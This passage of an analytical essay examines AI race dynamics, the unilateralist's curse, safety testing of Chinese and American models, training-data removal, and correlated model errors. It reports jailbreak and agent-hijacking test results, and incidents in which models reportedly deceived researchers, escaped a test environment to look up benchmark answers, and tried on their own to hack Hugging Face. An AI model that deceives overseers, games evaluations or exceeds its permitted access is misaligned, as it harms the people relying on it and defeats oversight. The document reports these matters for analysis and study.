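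The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. In the fullest analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect of race position was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seemed to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The evidence that players copy an unsafe rival is therefore stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

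Every race in the experiment had two players, so the results cannot show the effect of adding a competitor. The setback also affected only the winner, while the main fear about advanced AI is a disaster that affects everyone.

Pham and colleagues repeated the game with language models as players and extended it to groups of up to five. They found no consistent effect of group size across the seven models they tested. Some models changed their behaviour as the group grew, but not all in the same way. The result is surprising because the rules reward safety less in larger groups. The players share a fixed benefit of 4 points a round, and each player who chooses Safe loses 1 point. If everyone chooses Safe, each player gains 0.33 points a round in a group of three, breaks even in a group of four and loses 0.2 points in a group of five.

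The models may not have understood these incentives. Pham and colleagues first checked whether each model could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still fail at the other two tasks, and some changed their choices when the researchers described the same game differently. The results are better evidence of the limits of using language models as stand-ins for companies than of what companies would do.

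### The case for racing and the case against it

The best-known argument for racing is about countries rather than companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and reject it in *Against racing to AGI*. The argument assumes that AI at least as capable as the best human experts in every field could be built soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

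They express the argument as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each does worse than if neither had.

Supporters of racing also argue that delay would do little for safety, because researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, and those models may help with the research. They add that early success would bring economic and medical benefits sooner.

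The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a leader some reason to stay ahead. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams, it can choose complete safety. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions. A leader that cuts precautions to extend its lead gains no safety unless it slows down later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the points in the game leave out most of the danger. Racing makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, that a winner misuses it, or that a country attacks to stop a rival from winning. AI could also disrupt institutions faster than they can adapt, or people could gradually hand over so much power to it that they can't take it back. If a second racer adds enough to these dangers, racing is no longer the better choice for a country, even if its rival races.

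In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the first country to build superintelligent AI could dominate the rest. They cite arguments that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from such an AI, and that spying could make any advantage brief. The short lags between American and Chinese models make a lasting lead look harder to achieve, although an AI that speeds up its own development could widen the gap.

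Another objection is that racing can provoke a rival to race too. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke it to do so. China's official emphasis on applications supports this view, but its leading laboratories openly pursue human-level AI. American policy alone is therefore unlikely to determine whether China races, though it may affect how fast.

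Much of the disagreement is about whether safety knowledge comes with time or only with more capable models. In Gan's model, researchers learn steadily over time, so delay is valuable. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and even laboratories that followed a common rule would not slow down. Supporters of racing are right that some research needs stronger models, but researchers also need time to study each model, and faster releases leave them less time.

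Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, both wanted democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Wanting democracies to develop AI first is compatible with supporting a slowdown if each company wants everyone to slow down but fears doing so alone.

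### What developers have done

There is clear evidence that rivals' releases change developers' priorities, but much less evidence that they change specific safety decisions. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and moved resources away from other planned products. This shows that OpenAI was under competitive pressure, but not that it weakened its safety tests.

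Other cases suggest that companies put commercial goals ahead of safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it reportedly broke the promise and that it disbanded the team in 2024. Tan adds that several safety researchers left leading laboratories that year, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. These events fit the race models, but a company without close rivals might also neglect safety to earn money sooner or save computing power.

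Developers sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons despite competition. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

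The cancellation shows that a developer can give up a stronger product in the middle of a race. But it was a fairly easy test of restraint, because OpenAI still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Customers would also have had reason to avoid a model that ignored their instructions. Anthropic's decision to delay wider release of its Mythos model is stronger evidence of restraint, because the concern was that the model was too capable rather than too unreliable.

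The link between rivalry and weaker precautions is easier to see in government policy than in company decisions. Governments give their reasons in public, while a company that shortens a safety test because of a rival has a strong incentive not to disclose it. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. The EU weakened its AI Act for a similar reason.

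## How the least careful developer sets the level of risk

A new developer can raise the risk even if it puts no pressure on its competitors. One careless release is enough to cause some harms, and each additional developer able to make such a release raises the chance that one will happen.

Some harms depend on how careful developers are on average. If chatbots give bad medical advice, the harm from each one is roughly proportional to its number of users, so a careless developer with 2 per cent of the users can cause only a small part of the total. Deliberate misuse is different because a criminal can choose which model to use. Suppose a closed model has a hacking ability of 100, but its safeguards limit a criminal to 40. A weaker open-weight model has an ability of 70 and no effective safeguards, so the criminal will choose it. If the closed model's developer improves its safeguards so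 that a criminal gets only 20, the average available from the two models falls from 55 to 45, but the criminal still gets 70 from the open model.

The risk from misuse depends mostly on the most capable model that people can misuse freely. A careless developer with a strong model adds a great deal to this risk, but very little if a stronger unguarded model is already available.

### The unilateralist's curse

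Developers with good intentions can still make a harmful release, because they can misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this problem for any group whose members can each act without the others' consent. In their model, N actors consider an action with a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, a single actor wrongly takes a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one actor does so is

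P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful release as safe, the chance that someone releases it is 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with 20.

The outcome in the model depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth. This happens even when nobody is selfish or biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

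N includes only developers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, so most national projects do not add to it. But as training costs fall, more developers reach any given level of capability, and N grows. Each new model also requires a new decision, so five developers that each make four independent decisions together run the same 64 per cent risk as 20 developers that make one each.

Real developers also gain customers and prestige from a release, which may make them too optimistic about its safety. If each of five developers had a 20 per cent chance of misjudgement instead of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 67 per cent.

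### Shared judgements, votes and vetoes

The 64 per cent figure assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. In practice they read much of the same research and run many of the same tests. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledged that real actors are likely to share information. The table shows how much this could matter if all developers reach the same judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

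| Developers | Harmful release if all judge independently | Harmful release if they share a judgement half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% |

Correlation between developers' judgments lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The spread of development across countries probably weakens the correlation, because developers with different governments, customers and aims are less likely to judge a release the same way.

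A majority vote would help much more if judgements were independent. If five developers judged independently, the probability of the three mistaken votes needed for a harmful release would be only about 0.1 per cent. If they shared a judgement half of the time, the vote would go wrong about 2.6 per cent of the time, because all five would then make the same mistakes. A reader's comment on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point, that many people who take their opinion from one guru provide little more evidence than the guru alone.

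Developers could also correct for the curse without a vote, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for actors who initially think an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and whose errors in estimating its value are as large as the typical differences in value between actions. If there are two such actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. To use this method, a developer would need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a company that holds back could lose business to one that does not.

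Scientists have sometimes decided together whether to pursue risky research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. AI developers would find such an agreement harder to reach, since they compete for customers and work under rival governments.

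Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If each of 20 developers has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a good release for a harmful one, and any of them can veto it, they will block it 64 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Developers can reconsider a blocked release later, but they can't undo a harmful open-weight one. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a model that could help cause mass deaths than for an ordinary coding assistant.

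The essay argues that unilateral action has mostly been good, citing people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who pioneered hand-washing in hospitals, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It adds that social pressure and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold back most change. Where a danger is obvious, as with weapons technology, the essay sees well-meaning people who act alone as a minor part of the problem.

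Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have improved history. They suggest that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, or that past societies were too deferential and the unilateralist's curse usefully offset this. Their 2013 version adds that science may have been one long gamble that happened to turn out well.

The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can correct a mistake in time. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that institutions often catch errors later. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite a warning about side effects, because later trials are designed to find such effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. Regulation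 of AI has grown since 2016, but once a developer has published the weights of a harmful model, later testing cannot prevent people from using it.

### How safeguards differ between developers

Government tests show large differences in safeguards, though they don't measure carelessness alone. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and its parent body, NIST, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

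Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details. This weakness mainly harms people who use the model and those they deal with, so the damage depends on how widely the model is used, but a model that helps with malicious requests can put anyone at risk, even if few people use it.

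A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. It was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released it in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It tried them alone and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model it tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, but attacks that CAISI developed for each model worked better on it than on closed American models.

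The results were worse when the harmful purpose was less obvious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which an agent had to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, or attack program, and the model didn't refuse at any point. Security researchers do the same kind of work to show that a flaw is serious, so a model can't easily tell from the task alone whether the user is an attacker.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model with a high score therefore has weak refusals, but its answers would not necessarily help someone build a weapon.

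The comparison also partly reflects the choice to publish weights. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that protect their public versions. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as anyone who downloaded them could. This is a sensible way to test what a criminal could use, but it doesn't show how careful Z.ai is with its hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

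CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy West Point, describes a pilot benchmark in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism compared the major closed and open-weight models on how readily they would help terrorists and how useful that help would be. Safety results were poor overall, and open-weight models modified to stop them refusing had almost no guardrails left.

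Closed models don't guarantee safety. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria mostly use closed AI models to plan attacks. Semafor also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggests testing all powerful models.

### What Kimi K3 could do

A model without effective safeguards is dangerous only if it is capable enough. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

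Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, these averages understate the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven.

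In the same evaluation, Kimi K3 also tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable American models, with their outer safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

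The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model.

A low success rate can still be a problem when failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition helps much less against a company that notices the first failure and responds, and it doesn't help if the model can't do the task at all, as may be true of the Chrome flaws.

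### Safety work at Chinese laboratories

Safety work by Chinese developers varies as much as their test results. According to CAISI, Z.ai did not publish its own results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Yet the model refused most openly malicious requests, so Z.ai probably did some safety training. The low refusal rates of DeepSeek's 2025 models are therefore weak evidence about other Chinese laboratories.

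Moonshot has been more open about one danger, its models' ability to hack. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it measured how well the model could write exploits, tried to reduce that ability and published the results. It also had reasons other than safety to be cautious. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned NVIDIA chips. In August the company drew scrutiny because Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

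OpenAI, a closed American developer, had a similar failure. The Decoder reported in July that its models had tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer that is the least careful in one respect may be fairly careful in another, so a single ranking of countries would hide important differences.

### Why developers can't recall released weights

A developer that keeps its model closed can respond to a mistake, but one that publishes the weights loses nearly all control once people have copied them to their own machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that current governance is not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

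| Safeguard | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can detect misuse and cut off a user | No effect on private copies |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can update them at any time | The person running the copy decides whether to use them |
| Training the model to refuse | Adds to the other protections | Users can often undo it cheaply |
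| Removing dangerous training data | Limits what the model learns | Stays in effect unless someone teaches the model what it lacks |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

The unilateralist's curse is more serious for open-weight releases because a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them. Criminals can keep using them for as long as they are useful, whereas withdrawing a closed model can stop the damage from a mistaken release.

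If a second developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the first open release only brings the danger from such a model forward by three months. A developer might use this argument to justify its own release, but if several developers reason this way, each may publish because it expects the others to. The argument is also weaker if the first release gives later developers a model to build on.

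Open weights have benefits too. They let outside researchers study a model's internals and, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes, let users run the model without sending private data to a provider. These benefits are a reason to look for safeguards that still work after release.

### Removing dangerous training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use an ability it has, while removing the relevant training data aims to stop the model from gaining that ability. Someone who downloads a model trained without that data has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data, skill and computing power.

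*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased its post-training, although the company had not set out to build a hacking model. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot tested the released model and a version trained without them on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let it run any code on the target.

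| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One reason may be that writing exploits draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* states, so the cuts presumably left much of what the older model had learned. The method might work better for specialised knowledge that a model rarely needs for anything else.

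This modest cut was enough to make Kimi K3.1 Pro score below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, which it would otherwise have beaten. On this test, Moonshot avoided giving criminals anything better than they could already download. A much deeper cut would have done little to protect the public, because criminals could still have used DeepSeek's model. All the figures come from Moonshot's own test, which outsiders can't check.

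Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. It reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The principle sets no fixed limit, so if American laboratories advance quickly, Moonshot can publish more dangerous models and still keep to it.

### The value of a defender's head start

A weaker model adds less to the risk once defenders have a stronger one, but how much less depends on how they have used their head start. They can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before criminals have a similar tool. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this head start at four to seven months for cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

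A fix protects only the systems whose owners install it. Suppose defenders find 90 per cent of the flaws that a new open model could exploit, and 60 per cent of systems have the fixes by the time its weights are released. The fixes would then stop 54 per cent of possible attacks, and 46 per cent would still work. If defenders found every flaw, 40 per cent would still work. Getting fixes onto 90 per cent of systems instead would cut the figure to 19 per cent. A better model for defenders is therefore of limited use to a small company that rarely updates its software.

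Low prices help attackers who want to try many targets. At the prices UK AISI used in July, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was much less capable, but on the smaller tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, it cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The same prices help defenders check large amounts of old code.

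Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used them to fend off the attack by OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder, though this took considerable effort. Moonshot argues that its model can help teams audit old code that rarely gets a security review. This benefit is greatest for organisations that can't access the strongest closed models or can't send them confidential code.

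The models that criminals can download are still becoming more capable. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier one. It was the first open-weight model to do so, and Moonshot released its weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Neither model completed the hardest network.

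The result qualifies Moonshot's claim of restraint. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below another open model at writing exploits, but it set a new high for open models on long attacks. Those attacks also require planning and persistence, which are general skills that removing security data does not target.

UK AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Risk can still grow when the gap is constant, because an open model that is five months behind today can do much more than one that was five months behind a year ago. Well-run organisations that keep their systems up to date may face little extra danger. The added risk falls mainly on hospitals, small firms and public offices with old software and few security staff, and five months may be too little time for many of them to prepare.

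Defenders may gain even less from a head start against biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine or drug has to go through trials, production and distribution. UK AISI's estimate of the gap covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't show how long defenders would have in biology.

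## When different systems fail together

One argument for pluralisation is that variety keeps a single fault from affecting every system at once. The argument holds only if different systems fail for different reasons.

Suppose a hospital can use any of three AI systems, so it is in trouble only when all three fail together. If each fails independently 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a common cause, such as a bad update to software they all use, makes all three fail 5 per cent of the time, and that each also fails separately 5 per cent of the time. Each system then fails 9.75 per cent of the time, about as often as before. But the chance that all three fail together is

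0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times the figure for independent systems. Testing each system on its own would not reveal the difference. Adding a fourth system would cut the independent figure to 0.01 per cent, but the figure for systems with a common cause of failure would stay at about 5 per cent if that cause affected the new system too.

Shared causes of failure can sometimes reduce risk. The chance that at least one of the three systems fails is 19 per cent with the common cause, compared with 27 per cent if they are independent. Independence is therefore more dangerous when one failure is enough for a disaster, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model, although it is still safer when one working system is enough, as with backups.

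### One algorithm for everyone

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crops if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse even without such a shock.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would have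 a separate ranking, which might correct a mistake in the algorithm's ranking.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. With a standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, a firm can expect a hire worth:

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
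|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both choose it. They get 6.18, but would get 6.21 if both used evaluators.

The loss in this example is tiny, and there is a limit to how large it can get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own source of advice. This holds for any number of firms, provided that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as sources break this condition, and disappears if they can break it without limit. A systematic flaw in a widely used model could break the condition this way, so the proof is less reassuring about shared flaws than about ordinary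 random errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Using models from several developers would avoid the problem if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

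| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement also varied between pairs of models. In the Hugging Face data, it was about 7 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company and 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

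Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model rejected had a poor chance with the others.

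Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, κ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

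Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary check suggested that switching from the transformer architecture to Mamba may not be enough to reverse this trend. Models with different designs may therefore still make similar mistakes.

### Hard questions and shared flaws

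Models can fail on the same questions without sharing a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the questions in a test are easy and two models never get them wrong, while each independently fails a fifth of the hard ones. Each model then fails 10 per cent of the test. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will fail on 1 per cent of the questions, but they both fail on 2 per cent because all their failures are in the hard half.

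*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, which analysts also use to compare models' capabilities. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement in the Helm data and made some of it slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide a real shared flaw. If all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models were added to the sample.

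In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families more closely than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists among these models, but could not determine whether it exists in the Helm data.

Two models can fail together because they share a flaw or because a question is too hard for both. Either way, a hospital using one to back up the other has no working backup, and the right remedy depends on the cause. More varied models could help with a shared flaw, but a question too hard for every available model calls for a better model or a person.

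The way researchers calculate errors can also make them look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither was biased towards yes or no.

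Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined how often 67 frontier models all failed on the same problem. On open-ended mathematics and coding, estimates based on standard pairwise correlations were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed. But with 67 models and a handful of options, at least one is likely to be right by luck, and a user would still have to know which one.

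### American and Chinese models compared

American and Chinese models often write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a product description. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were. Among the 25 models they analysed in detail, the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, almost as high as the 0.82 it scored with another Chinese model, from Alibaba's Qwen family.

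In a follow-up, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found this evidence weaker than it looked. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score fairly high for similarity even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 81 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

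It is hard to judge whether this is unusual without answers from people to compare. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models with human readers on a different task, picking out the important sentences in a text, and found that the models agreed with one another more than the readers did.

Tests with right and wrong answers show both differences and shared weaknesses. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) tested six models on choosing English equivalents for Chinese internet slang. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often chose an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more prone to overly literal translations. Differences like these are useful even when two models are both wrong, because a user who sees them disagree knows to check.

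*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, found that all seven American and Chinese model families often sent unusable replies during joint projects. More than half of the 480 replies were unusable, with failure rates from 30 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These figures do not measure whether the models fail on the same occasions, so a second model could still rescue some of the projects.

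### Where the similarities come from

Developers everywhere first train their models on much of the same web text, and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) suggests that models get many of their shared habits from this stage. The researchers fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1, which had learned only to predict text, on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed it how to write metaphors, and although none was about time or compared anything to a river, the model still developed favourite comparisons. When the researchers added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and used rivers in 48 per cent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to change what it wrote. Local fine-tuning may therefore leave in place much of what models have in common.

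Models trained on the same text can also learn the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items, or 5.7 per cent. If every item were equally hard, four models that erred independently would each have to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many shared errors.

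A shared base model links systems more directly. The national projects that build on Llama could all inherit a flaw in its weights, unless later training removed it.

Distillation can spread a model's habits between rival countries. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify a text's author. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Qwen3.8 27B and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. It could recognise these developers' earlier models, so the newer ones seem to have become more like Claude and GPT. This fits reports from US agencies and Anthropic of distillation, including a 17-day campaign by Zhipu against Claude Opus 4.8.

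Distillation can change how a model acts as well as its style, although a similar style does not prove that models make similar mistakes. In a controlled experiment in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), training a model on Claude's outputs raised the similarity between its tool use and Claude's from 0.59 to 0.72. A Chinese company with its own chips and design can therefore still produce a model with some of Claude's habits.

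Shared chips and software can cause failures unrelated to what a model has learned. A fault in NVIDIA's software could affect competing developers at once, and a halt at TSMC would delay new chips for most of them. Using a variety of chips and software helps protect against these failures. The software fault that silently corrupted a medical image model on Huawei's chips did not affect the reference version. A second supplier also helps if a government blocks access to the first, even if their models are similar.

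Attackers can exploit similarities too. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers to find a prompt that exploits a weakness, then try that prompt on other models. It is more likely to work if the models share a base or much of their training. But CAISI's tests showed that safeguards differ a lot between developers. GLM-5.2 also resisted public hijacking attacks better than attacks tailored to it. Variety therefore probably protects better against ready-made attacks than against attacks adapted to a particular model.

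### When one model checks another

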